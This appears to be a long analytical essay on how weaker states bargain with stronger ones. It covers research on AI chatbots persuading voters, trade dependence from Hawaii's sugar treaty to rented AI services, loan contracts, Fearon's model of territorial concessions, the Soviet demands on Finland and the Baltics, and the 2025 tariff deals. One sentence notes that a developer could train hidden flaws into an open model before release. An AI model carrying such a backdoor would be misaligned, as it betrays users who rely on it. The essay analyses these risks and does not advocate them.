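The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

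The same models can get people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The set-ups that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A foreign government could therefore use one approach to soften opposition to a treaty and another to get the treaty's supporters to vote or lobby.

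Election results may be harder to move than treaty votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which AI shifted support for American presidential candidates by 2 to 3 points, but support for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by 10 or more. Voters probably had firmer views on the candidates than on the drug measure, and most would know even less about a technical treaty with an unfamiliar partner.

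In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is a serious weakness in an election campaign, but it matters less for a treaty, which needs approval only once. If the public changes its mind the following year, it may find leaving the treaty far harder than refusing it would have been.

Getting people to listen is the harder problem for the persuader. The participants were paid, and the conversations with debaters and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would choose to spend that long discussing a foreign power's proposal with its chatbot. But many do ask general-purpose chatbots about politics, and the company that builds a chatbot can influence which positions it will argue for. If a weaker state's citizens rely on AI from the country that made the offer, the weaker state's government may not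 be able to tell whether they are getting neutral advice.

The weaker state can use AI to make the opposite case. Persuasion training made a small open model, which anyone can download, as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024. Warnings also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants beforehand that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the change in opinion by about half. Naming the position the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. A warning would also make people more resistant to an AI arguing for a good deal. Nobody has tested how long the protection lasts.

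The voting rule matters as much as any of these factors. Suppose 46% of voters favour a treaty just before a referendum. In the debater experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. At that rate, the AI would need to talk to about 15% of voters to reach a majority, and about 80% to reach two-thirds.

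## How benefits turn into dependence

An agreement can benefit the weaker side every year and still leave it less able to refuse the next demand. Its firms and ministries reorganize around what the stronger side buys or supplies, and they lose their old customers and suppliers. The weaker side becomes dependent, in the sense that ending the exchange would hurt it much more than the stronger side.

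### Hirschman's influence effect

The economist Albert Hirschman described this process in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). One of his main cases was Nazi Germany, which offered to buy its smaller neighbours' crops, often above the world price. Farmers planted more of what Germany wanted, and merchants stopped looking for other customers. Germany could then win concessions because everyone knew it could stop buying. Hirschman called this the "influence effect" of trade.

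Suppose a large country and a small one trade goods worth 50 a year with each other. That is 5% of the large country's total trade of 1,000, but 80% of the small country's total of 62.5. If this trade stops, both lose the same amount, but the small country has to replace a much larger share of its trade.

The damage also depends on how easily each side can find another partner. If the small country could sell the same goods elsewhere for 10% less, it would lose 5 a year instead of 50. Hirschman observed that some products had only one real market, as New Zealand butter did in England and Bulgarian tobacco did in Germany.

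A government weighing an offer has to estimate how much accepting would worsen its position if the deal later ended. Suppose a deal raises a country's income from 100 to 130, but after ten years of adjustment the country would get only 80 if the deal ended. The stronger side can then demand concessions worth up to 50, which is more than the 30 the country gained. The country is still better off than before the deal if the concessions are worth less than 30.

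### Why expecting a deal can be enough

A small country can become dependent on a larger one before it signs an agreement. *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (McLaren 1994; final version 1997) builds on an argument by Marjorie Bowker, a retired Canadian judge who campaigned against the 1988 trade agreement with the United States. Either country could cancel that agreement on six months' notice, which some Canadians saw as a way out. Bowker replied that Canadian firms would by then have re-equipped their factories for American customers, so the US government could threaten to cancel whenever it wanted a concession.

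Suppose a small country has 100 firms, each earning $1 million a year at home. A firm that converts its factory to serve the large country's market would earn $1.6 million under free trade, but only $0.2 million if the border stays closed. The large country wants a yearly payment for opening its market, and the small country would fund it by taxing all its firms equally. The two governments split the gains from a deal evenly.

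If the firms wait until the governments have agreed terms, the small country gains $60 million from trade and pays half of it, so each firm keeps $1.3 million. If the firms convert beforehand, the country would be $140 million worse off without a deal than with one. It therefore pays half of that, $70 million, and each firm keeps $0.9 million, which is less than it earned before trade was a prospect.

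The firms convert anyway, because a firm that kept selling at home would earn $1 million, pay about the same $0.7 million in tax, and keep only $0.3 million. Each owner is right to convert and has no reason to consider how this affects the government's bargaining position.

In McLaren's model, workers choose an industry first and the governments negotiate afterwards. A small country that expects negotiations can end up worse off than if it had expected a trade war, and even than if it had never traded. This happens when the two economies are similar, or when the goods the country exports are poor substitutes for those it imports. If the economies differ enough and the goods are close enough substitutes, the ordinary gains from trade outweigh the loss of bargaining power.

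The model has only two countries, which makes the danger look greater than it usually is. If the converted firms in the example could earn $0.9 million each by selling to a third country, the government would pay $35 million for the deal and each firm would keep $1.25 million. A government can protect itself by agreeing terms before its firms invest, although firms may start investing on a rumour of talks. McLaren suggests supporting industries that compete with imports, so the country needs the deal less.

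### How much a dominant supplier can demand

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how much a dominant country can demand from those who rely on it. In the model, governments first choose policies such as subsidies for home suppliers. The dominant country then tells foreign firms to meet its demands or lose access to what it controls. It can demand at most the difference between what the firms earn with access and what they would earn without it.

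Suppose a country's banks earn 100 using an American payment system and would earn 70 using a domestic one. The US government can demand up to 30 before the banks leave. It can raise that limit by improving the American system or by discouraging the banks from using the alternative. Cheap exports can serve the same purpose because they draw customers away from other suppliers.

A payment system becomes more useful as more people join it, so each bank that moves to the American system makes the home system a little less useful for the banks that remain. Banks ignore this effect when they choose a system. Without government intervention, firms therefore diversify too little, and their country has a poor alternative when the United States makes a demand.

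Governments acting separately make the opposite mistake. In the simplest version of the model, the dominant country takes the whole difference of 30, so the banks keep only the 70 they could have earned at home. Their government can do better by banning the American system and building up the home one until it yields, say, 75. But each country that leaves also makes the American system less useful to the others, and no government takes that loss into account. The world ends up with many small, inefficient systems, and every country would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences. Clayton and colleagues regard a complete split as an extreme case, but their fuller model also tends to produce too much separation.

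The dominant country loses too, because it has little power over countries that have left. It can therefore gain by credibly promising to demand less. In the example, a country that expected to keep 85 of the 100 would have no reason to leave.

A little diversification can remove much of the danger. Clayton and colleagues note that a supplier with 95% of a market is much more powerful than one with 85%, because the extra 10% supplied by others gives a medium-sized country an alternative. In the kind of production function they use, losing a supplier with share *s* multiplies the cost of an input by (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power 1/(*e* − 1), where *e* measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. The table shows the result for an input that is easy to replace (*e* = 5) and one that is hard to replace (*e* = 2).

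| Share of the supplier that leaves | Cost if switching is easy | Cost if switching is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 20 times |
| 85% | 1.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 40% | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |

Moving 10% of purchases to another supplier helps far more when an input comes almost entirely from one source than when several suppliers already share the market. A government with a limited budget should therefore look for the few inputs that depend on a single source. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services a country uses, while China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

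### Sugar and the Hawaiian kingdom

In the early 1870s Hawaii was an independent kingdom of about 57,000 people, and a high American tariff limited how much sugar its planters could profitably grow. The planters helped elect King Kalākaua in 1874, and he at once sought a trade agreement with the United States, according to La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii*. The two countries signed one in 1875, and from 1876 Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free.

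In the treaty text published by the State Department, the king promises not to lease any port or territory to another power, or grant it special rights there, while the treaty lasts. American History (2013) reports that the American envoy predicted generous trade would "hold those islands with hooks of steel".

The treaty was worth about two cents a pound to Hawaiian growers, because other foreign growers still paid the tariff, which kept the American price high. Sugar exports to the United States rose from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890. The plantations employed 3,921 people in 1872 and 20,536 in 1892, many of them contract workers from China, Japan and Portugal. By 1890, 99% of Hawaii's exports went to the United States, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Annexation of Hawaii*. Hawaii had once sold wheat and potatoes to California,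 but it came to import most of its food.

After the treaty's first term ended in 1883, either side could cancel it on a year's notice. By then the planters had invested in land and irrigation that would be worth far less without the American market. The United States asked for Pearl Harbor as a condition of renewal. Kalākaua opposed this, but his opponents at home imposed a new constitution and new ministers on him in July 1887, and he signed the renewal in October. *Convention—Hawaiian Islands*, in the Statutes at Large, extended the treaty for at least seven more years and gave the United States the exclusive right to enter the harbour and maintain a naval station there.

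Three years later Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which ended the duty on imported sugar and paid American growers two cents a pound. Hawaii's sugar was still duty-free, as the treaty promised, but this no longer gave it any advantage. Hawaii's exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892.

In 1891 Secretary of State James Blaine offered to pay Hawaiian growers the same two cents. *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894* (Castle, 1999) lists his conditions as a permanent naval station at Pearl Harbor, notice before Hawaii made a treaty with any other country, and the right to land troops to restore order. Queen Liliʻuokalani, who had just succeeded her brother, rejected all of it. In January 1893, after she proposed a new constitution, a group made up largely of American and European residents overthrew her with the help of the American envoy and troops from a US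 warship. The new government asked for annexation. President Grover Cleveland opposed it, and the United States did not annex Hawaii until July 1898, during its war with Spain.

The case that the treaty caused this outcome is strongest for Pearl Harbor, because the United States made the harbour an explicit condition of renewal when the planters could not afford to lose their market. It is weaker for the overthrow, because the queen's constitution set off the revolt and the rebels had American troops nearby. Still, La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, conclude that the treaty contributed significantly. It enriched the planters, and the loss of its benefits in 1890 gave many of them a reason to want annexation, which would entitle them to the American payment.

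La Croix and Grandy describe the 1890 tariff as opportunism by the United States, which knew Hawaii was trapped. Castle, who studied the debates in Washington, finds that Hawaii hardly figured in them. Republicans were arguing about the price of sugar for American voters and about markets in Latin America. Castle's account fits the record of the debates better. It is also more worrying for a small state, because it means a dependent country can suffer badly from a decision made without it in mind.

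The treaty explains the annexation least well. In 1894 a new American tariff restored the planters' advantage, yet Hawaii's leaders still wanted to join the United States. Econlib's *Hawaii*, a chapter by the tariff historian Frank Taussig, attributes this mainly to sugar, since the United States could cancel the treaty on a year's notice but could not easily undo annexation. Congress agreed only when war in the Pacific made the islands more valuable to the navy. Nearly every other Pacific kingdom lost its independence in the nineteenth century, so Hawaii might have lost its own even without the treaty.

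### Hambantota and the debt trap

Loans can also create dependence. The best-known modern example is Hambantota, a port in southern Sri Lanka that the government built with more than $1 billion in Chinese loans, starting in 2007. The port lost money. In 2017 Sri Lanka leased it for 99 years to China Merchants, a Chinese state-owned company, for $1.12 billion. Earlier that year, the Indian commentator Brahma Chellaney had popularised the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy", and the port became the standard example of a lender deliberately offering loans a country cannot repay in order to seize the asset.

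Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire dispute this in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth* (2021). Sri Lankan politicians had wanted the port for decades, and Canadian and Danish engineering firms had studied it before China lent anything. China did not take the port in place of repayment. Sri Lanka still owed the loans after the lease, and it used China Merchants' payment to build up its foreign currency reserves. It needed dollars largely because of its debts to international bondholders.

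That evidence refutes the claim that China seized the port for unpaid debts, but the loans may still have reduced Sri Lanka's freedom to act. In August 2022, after India objected, Sri Lanka asked China to postpone a visit to Hambantota by the *Yuan Wang 5*, a ship that tracks satellites and missiles. It let the ship dock a few days later. At the time, Sri Lanka had stopped paying its foreign debts and needed China's agreement to restructure them. Its dependence had limits, though, since it banned foreign research ships for a year in 2024.

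Loan contracts are evidence of what Chinese lenders want. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and 24 developing countries. Many barred the borrower from revealing the terms. Close to three-quarters required the borrower to keep the debt out of joint restructuring with other creditors. Every contract from the China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default, which would let the bank demand early repayment.

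AidData, a research laboratory in Virginia that helped to collect those contracts, later studied what Chinese lenders take as security. *How China Collateralizes* (2025) found that they prefer cash in bank accounts they can control, and rarely rely on ports or other infrastructure. The cash often comes from the borrower's oil or mineral exports. A lender with access to such an account does not need to seize a loss-making port. The borrower has less money available in a crisis, and other creditors may not know that the cash is pledged.

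The contracts therefore show that Chinese lenders gave themselves ways to pressure borrowers, which is a narrower claim than the debt trap. They do not show that the lenders used those clauses or hoped the borrowers would fail.

### Rented AI and downloaded AI

Countries that use AI built elsewhere mostly rent it. The model runs in a data centre controlled by its developer or a cloud company, so the supplier can cut off a customer almost at once. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they were based. Ordinary cloud software carries the same risk. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

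The longer a state has relied on a service, the more damage a cut-off does. A tax office can go back to its old methods after a month of using a hosted model, but after five years the staff who knew those methods may have left, much as Hawaii's farmers had given up wheat.

The United States is open about wanting other countries to rely on its AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, describes the administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. A buyer gets a working system on good credit terms, but every part of it is subject to US export rules.

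Some deals have required more than money. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates was to get advanced American chips. In return, it promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. That condition worked like a third-country clause, since it made a later return to Chinese suppliers more expensive.

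Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that most countries without their own frontier models (the most capable ones) will by default bear the risks of AI and get little of the benefit. The leading companies use their best models to build the next ones and reinvest what they earn, so Leicht expects their lead to grow. Other countries might still become richer in absolute terms, but once their economies run on American models, they could hardly refuse if the US government asked for territory or a military base.

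Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, but doubts that they will. A more practical option is to become hard to replace, by hosting data centres for American companies in return for access to every model sold in the United States, and by keeping control of scarce inputs such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. In Hirschman's terms, ending the relationship would then hurt both sides.

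The main counter-argument is that countries have more than one supplier. Several American companies compete for customers, although the US government could bind them all with a single order. Chinese developers also publish the weights (the numbers a computer needs to run a model) for many of their models. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model whatever the developer or its government later decides. Hawaii had no equivalent, because a sugar planter could not store up access to the American market.

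Some American companies already build on Chinese AI models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has also used a Chinese model as the base for one of its own.

Bowker's argument applies to software too, since companies that build products around a model find it expensive to switch to another. But China has less leverage over companies that use its open models than Washington has over a country that rents hosted ones, because a Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on a customer's own computers. It could withhold later versions, or it could have trained hidden flaws into the model before releasing it. Cheap Chinese models may also take customers from American developers of open models, which would leave fewer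 alternatives if the Chinese releases stopped.

Whether downloadable models answer Leicht's worry depends on how well an older or weaker model can replace the best one. The best open-weight models were some months behind in late 2026. That gap may hardly matter for translating documents or processing tax returns, and a country that already runs 15% of such work on its own copy is in the easy column of the table above. A few months could matter a great deal when defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest models, so the hard column fits that case better. A downloaded model also needs chips, and a country that buys nearly all its chips from American companies still depends on the United States to replace worn-out ones or meet growing demand.

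## When the stronger side cannot be held to its promises

A dependent state can at least try to rebuild its alternatives. Some offers require the weaker side to give up something harder to recover, its means of resisting the next demand. This makes the commitment problem worse, because the stronger side can then demand more at little risk.

### Giving up the forts

Suppose a state has territory worth 100 a year and a line of forts along its border. If a stronger neighbour attacked, the state could expect to keep 60 a year by fighting from the forts, allowing for the cost of the war. The neighbour demands the strip of land with the forts on it, which is worth 10 a year, and promises to ask for nothing more.

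Accepting leaves the state with 90 a year but without its forts. If it then had to fight, it could expect to keep only 20% of that, or 18. The neighbour can therefore demand everything above 18, and the state will have no better choice than to give in. If this second demand comes after a year, the state gets 90 in the first year and 18 in each later one. Refusing the first demand brings 60 a year, even if it leads to war. After two years, accepting has brought a total of 108, compared with 120 for refusing.

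The state should therefore refuse to hand over the forts, but it can offer a yearly payment instead. If war would bring the neighbour 30 a year, a payment of 35 would suit the neighbour better and leave the state with 65 and its forts. This works as long as the neighbour does not spend the money on a larger army.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out when a state should refuse demands that would weaken it in future bargaining. In the model, one state proposes a new border each year and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's chance of winning depends on the territory it held the year before. If losing a little territory makes a state only a little weaker, war never happens. Instead, the strong state takes a series of slices, each too small to be worth a war.

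In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the strong state takes *c*(1 − *d*)² of the territory each year. *c* is what a war would cost the weaker state, measured in years of income from the whole territory, and *d* is how much it values next year compared with this one. If *c* is 2 and *d* is 0.9, the strong state takes 2% a year, and a weaker state that starts with 40% loses it all in twenty years. If territory had no effect on strength, the strong state could demand *c*(1 − *d*), or 20%, at once, but would then stop. A state that foresees how losing territory will weaken it concedes much less each time, but it faces a new demand every year.

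Whether the stronger side ever stops demanding territory depends on how much strength each piece adds. If defence is easy, small losses hardly weaken a state, and the border settles near an even division unless the weaker state started with almost nothing. If attack is easy, a state that starts out clearly weaker loses all or nearly all of its territory.

Fearon finds that refusal and war make sense when a concession suddenly makes the other side much stronger, as giving up forts, a mountain pass or a river crossing might. Even then, the imbalance between the two sides has to be moderate. A state that could expect to keep 4 by fighting, but with war losses of 5, does better to give up its independence without fighting.

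Powell (2006) treats the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example of bargaining over future power. Hitler called the Czech borderlands his last territorial demand in Europe. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany have them, along with most of the country's fortifications. Less than six months later, German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost without a fight. But if Czechoslovakia had refused, it would have had to fight without Britain and France, so the forts may have been worth much less to it than they are in Powell's example.

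### Why weak states defy strong ones

A state may also refuse a demand that would not weaken it, because of what giving in would reveal. Suppose a strong state demands an island worth 10 and threatens to inflict a loss of 25 if refused. A weak state that expects no further demands should hand the island over. If it expects giving in to bring more demands worth 20, and resisting to prevent them, it should refuse, because it would lose 30 by giving in and 25 by resisting.

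A strong state that understood this could get the weak state to accept by adding a payment of just over 5. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that strong states often don't do this because they underestimate how much their targets worry about later demands. In Sechser's model, the weak state thinks a second confrontation is more likely than the strong state does, and the disagreement grows with the difference in power.

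Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, finds this assumption odd because a strong state has commitments in many places and so should worry more about its reputation, as the United States did during the Cold War. Debs also points out that a target that distrusts later terms can ask for more now.

That answer works for the island but not for the forts. A state that gives up its forts would need about 42 a year, in a form the neighbour could not take back, to make up for the later loss.

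Debs offers a different reason why unequal states fight. A strong state may expect to win so decisively that it will never need to make another concession. It hopes the weak state will collapse in the first battle, while the weak state hopes to survive that battle and wear the strong one down. Both hopes are rational if each side is unsure how well the other can fight and how long it will keep going.

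Standing firm can also be a mistake for a state with several enemies. Treisman (2004) shows that a state with limited resources may have to give in to one challenger to keep enough strength to deter another. In Treisman's models, giving in is the only stable outcome when fighting would bring very heavy losses.

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) studied how often threats work by collecting 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused.

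| Threats | Number | Target complied in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger had the larger military budget | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other nuclear balances | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger also made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger did not | 48 | 12.5% |

Kroenig (2013) argues that a dataset in which weakness seems to help must contain a coding error. In his own study, which used an older dataset of international crises, he found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents won more often. The two studies measure different things, since a state can win a crisis by resisting a demand as well as by making one.

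A likelier explanation is that strong and weak states make different threats. A weak state has reason to threaten a stronger one only when it is confident of success, while a strong state can risk failure or demand a lot. Many targets also give in to a strong state before it threatens them explicitly, and Sechser's rules exclude those cases. Kroenig rejects this explanation based on further statistical tests, but such tests can rarely settle the matter.

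The figures show that weak states often defy strong ones, but not that they are better off for it, because the failed threats include compromises and cases in which the strong state took what it wanted by force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, for example, and an American-led coalition drove its army out. Athens' threat to Melos would also count as a failure.

### Believing the threat but not the promise

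Every threat contains a promise, because "do this or I will hurt you" means little unless the speaker will hold back when the other side complies. A target should compare its chance of punishment if it refuses with its chance if it gives in. Giving in is worthwhile if the target would lose less by meeting the demand than the difference between the two chances multiplied by the harm. If the punishment would do 40 units of harm and meeting the demand would mean losing 10, for example, giving in is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than 25 percentage points.

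| Challenger's power | Chance of punishment after refusing | Chance after giving in | Harm avoided by giving in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 16 |
| Great | 90% | 20% | 28 |
| Overwhelming | 95% | 75% | 8 |

The target should give in to the first two challengers and refuse the third, although the third is the strongest.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested both effects of power on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The accounts varied in whether China or the United States was the stronger power in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had made further demands.

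Describing China as militarily superior raised people's belief in its threat by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in its promise by 0.18. On balance, they became less willing to resist, the opposite of what Goliath's curse predicts. Describing China as having kept its agreement with Vietnam raised belief in its promise by 0.34 points without lowering belief in its threat. That record reduced willingness to resist more than military superiority did.

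The typical participant thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues note that the net effect of extra power could reverse when the threat is already close to certain. Their participants also had nothing at stake and were advising the United States, which is not a weak state.

They explain defiance differently from Sechser. In Sechser's account, a weak state resists because resistance may prevent later demands. In theirs, it resists because the demands will come whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. The difference matters to a state deciding whether to resist despite heavy losses, because only in Sechser's account might resistance bring a lasting benefit.

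In an extreme case from 2017, the WannaCry attackers used a computer virus to lock the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Nobody could doubt the threat, because the attackers had already carried it out. But victims had little reason to think that paying would bring their files back, and *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that only about 300 had paid after a week.

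*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes several ways a stronger party can make its promises believable. It can attach a separate penalty to each demand, so that a country that gives way on fishing rights is freed from the fishing tariff even if a dispute over steel continues. It can restrain allies, legislators or agencies that might punish the target anyway. It can also reveal what it already knows about the target's misdeeds, so that the target need not fear that conceding will expose something new. A weak state can ask for all of these before it signs, and an honest counterpart would lose little by agreeing.

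### When the larger country refuses to trade

Fear of later conflict can also deter the stronger side. *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries of unequal size that may fight in the future. Each divides its income between consumption, savings and arms, and if they fight, their arms determine who gets the savings. The smaller country has less to lose and more to win, so it saves a smaller share of its income and spends a larger share on arms.

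Trade makes both countries richer, but the smaller one gains more for its size and puts more of the gain into arms. Suppose trade adds 5 to a large country's income of 1,000 and 20 to a small country's income of 100, and the small country spends half of its gain on weapons. If those weapons would cost the large country 40 in a conflict, a 10% chance of conflict means an expected loss of 4, so trade is still worthwhile. At 20%, the expected loss is 8, so the large country does better not to trade. In the model, trade leaves the large country worse off only when the difference in size is large enough.

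Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each gained a lot from trading with the other, and they kept trading until the fighting began. The United States depended much less on Japan than Japan did on American supplies, and it tightened its restrictions on Japan step by step before entering the Second World War. Garfinkel and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, not proof.

A generous trade offer from a much larger country could therefore be mildly reassuring, since a country that expected conflict would have reason to keep its partner poor. But the model leaves out dependence on trade. A state that uses trade to control its neighbours, as Nazi Germany did, may offer more of it when it expects conflict.

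### Bases in the Baltic, war in Finland

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union made demands of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland that resembled the demand for the forts. Germany had secretly agreed to leave all four countries to the Soviet Union, so none of them could expect German help.

The three Baltic states accepted Soviet bases between 28 September and 10 October 1939. In the treaties, the Soviet Union promised to respect their sovereignty, and it also gave Lithuania the city of Vilnius. Estonia agreed to admit up to 25,000 Soviet troops, more than its own peacetime army had. In June 1940 Moscow accused all three states of breaking the treaties and demanded that they form new governments and admit many more soldiers. None of the governments ordered its army to fight, and the Soviet Union annexed all three countries in August.

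Finland's talks in Moscow began on 12 October. The Soviet Union wanted to move the border away from Leningrad, lease a naval base at Hanko and take several islands. It also wanted Finland to demolish its fortifications on the Karelian Isthmus, the main invasion route. In return it offered about twice as much land further north. Finland offered smaller concessions, the talks failed, and the Red Army attacked on 30 November.

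The Finns held out for more than three months and then made peace. They lost about a tenth of their territory, far more than Moscow had first asked for, and had to lease Hanko anyway. Some 26,000 Finns had died, and more than 400,000 had to leave their homes. Finland fought the Soviet Union again from 1941 to 1944, on Germany's side, and lost again. But the Soviet Union never occupied the whole country, and Finland kept its own elected government.

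The choice each country made was not the only difference between them:

- **Terrain:** Finland had forests, lakes and a narrow, fortified isthmus, while the Baltic states were flatter and more open.
- **Time:** Estonia had only days to decide, with Soviet troops gathering at its border. Finland had several weeks, which it used to call up its reserves.
- **Outside help:** Britain and France were preparing to send troops through Norway and Sweden, which gave Stalin a reason to settle. They had no comparable route to the Baltic states.

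The promise Estonia accepted was clearly broken, but it is not clear that Estonia had a better choice. If it had fought alone, it would probably have lost its independence anyway, along with many more lives. The three Baltic countries might have done better by refusing together, although they had no joint plan to do so.

Whether Finland was right depends on what Moscow would have done once it had Hanko and the Finnish defence line had been demolished. The Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022) describes the invasion as an attempt to take territory and install a puppet Communist government. Moscow did announce such a government the day after the attack. In November 1940 the Soviet foreign minister asked Hitler for a free hand in Finland. Together with the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, these actions are good evidence that Moscow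 would have made further demands.

The evidence is not conclusive, because Moscow's aims could change. It took over the Baltic states just as France's collapse removed much of the outside pressure on it. In 1944 it had another chance to conquer Finland and settled for territory, reparations and a different base. By then it knew what losses to expect from fighting the Finns, which it might not have learned if Finland had given up its fortifications.

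### What the 2025 tariff deals protected

The tariff deals of 2025 tested American promises without a war. In July, the European Union and Japan agreed to a 15% tariff ceiling on most of their exports to the United States. Malaysia accepted a 19% tariff in October. In return, Japan promised $550 billion of investment, the EU promised to end its duties on American industrial goods, and Malaysia accepted the third-country clause.

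The EU's deal came under pressure within six months. In January 2026 President Trump announced an extra tariff on eight European countries, six of them EU members. It would start at 10%, rise to 25% in June, and last until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. The European Parliament stopped work on the EU's promised tariff cuts, governments prepared to retaliate, and share prices fell. Trump withdrew the threat within days. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most, but the EU could withhold its tariff cuts only because it had not yet made them.

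In February the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the 2025 tariffs did not allow the president to impose them. By then, more than 20 trading partners had opened their markets or made deals in response to the tariffs, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). They had made concessions for relief from tariffs that the law did not authorize, and the ruling helped countries that had refused to sign just as much.

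The relief was brief, because Trump used another law to impose a broad tariff, which expired after 150 days. The administration then put duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries for doing too little about forced labour. These duties also applied to the EU, Japan and Malaysia.

On 25 November the administration proposed higher tariffs on 14 trading partners, this time for producing more than world markets need. An official said the new duties would stay within the ceilings in Washington's trade agreements, according to Report's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners* (2026). The table shows rates from LB.ua's *Трамп оголосив про нові мита проти Китаю* (2026).

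| Partner | With a deal | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU and Japan | 15% | Not given |
| Malaysia | 18% | Not given |
| India | 17% | 25% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 35% |
| China | 20%, if its truce lasts | 40% |

China's rate would come on top of older duties of about 25% on some goods.

Signing therefore did not protect the EU from a threat over an unrelated issue, or exempt the EU, Japan or Malaysia from either of the replacement tariffs. But it has so far preserved a valuable limit on how high the general tariff can go. Without their deals, which are not yet complete, India and Vietnam would pay 8 and 15 percentage points more, respectively. Canada's refusal led to 50% duties on part of its exports.

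However, the comparison makes the deals look better than they are, because Washington sets the tariff rate both with and without a deal. India already pays 10% or 12.5% under the forced-labour duties, and the new tariff would not be added to them. Even if India signs, it will pay more than it does now.

The tariff ceilings have not yet faced their main test. The new tariffs cannot take effect before hearings in late January 2027, and Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, did not expect any of them for at least a couple of months, according to Boston 25 News' *US plans to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others*. A signatory can limit its losses by spreading its payments over many years, so that it always has something left to withhold. Japan has this protection only for the part of its promised investment that it has not yet spent.

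### Promises across a wider gap

Once a stronger party is almost certain to win, more power does little to strengthen its threats but can still make its promises less believable. This can happen even if its intentions stay the same, because the weaker side knows that the stronger one has less to lose by changing them later.

A counterpart that reasons far better creates a different difficulty. Fearon's model assumes that both sides know how each concession will affect their strength, and everyone could see what the forts were for. But such a counterpart could ask for ten things that all look minor, when one of them, like the forts, would make later demands harder to refuse. That one might be the right to update the software in a power grid, or a full record of how a ministry makes decisions. The weaker side should ask what each term is worth, and also which later demands it could still refuse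 after agreeing to it.

When the gap in power is wide enough, the weaker state no longer has a good reason to refuse. It could keep almost nothing by fighting, so it loses little by giving up its forts, and what happens to it then depends on what the stronger side wants. Refusing helps most earlier, while the weaker side can still inflict heavy losses on an attacker. That period may be short if the stronger side is gaining power quickly.

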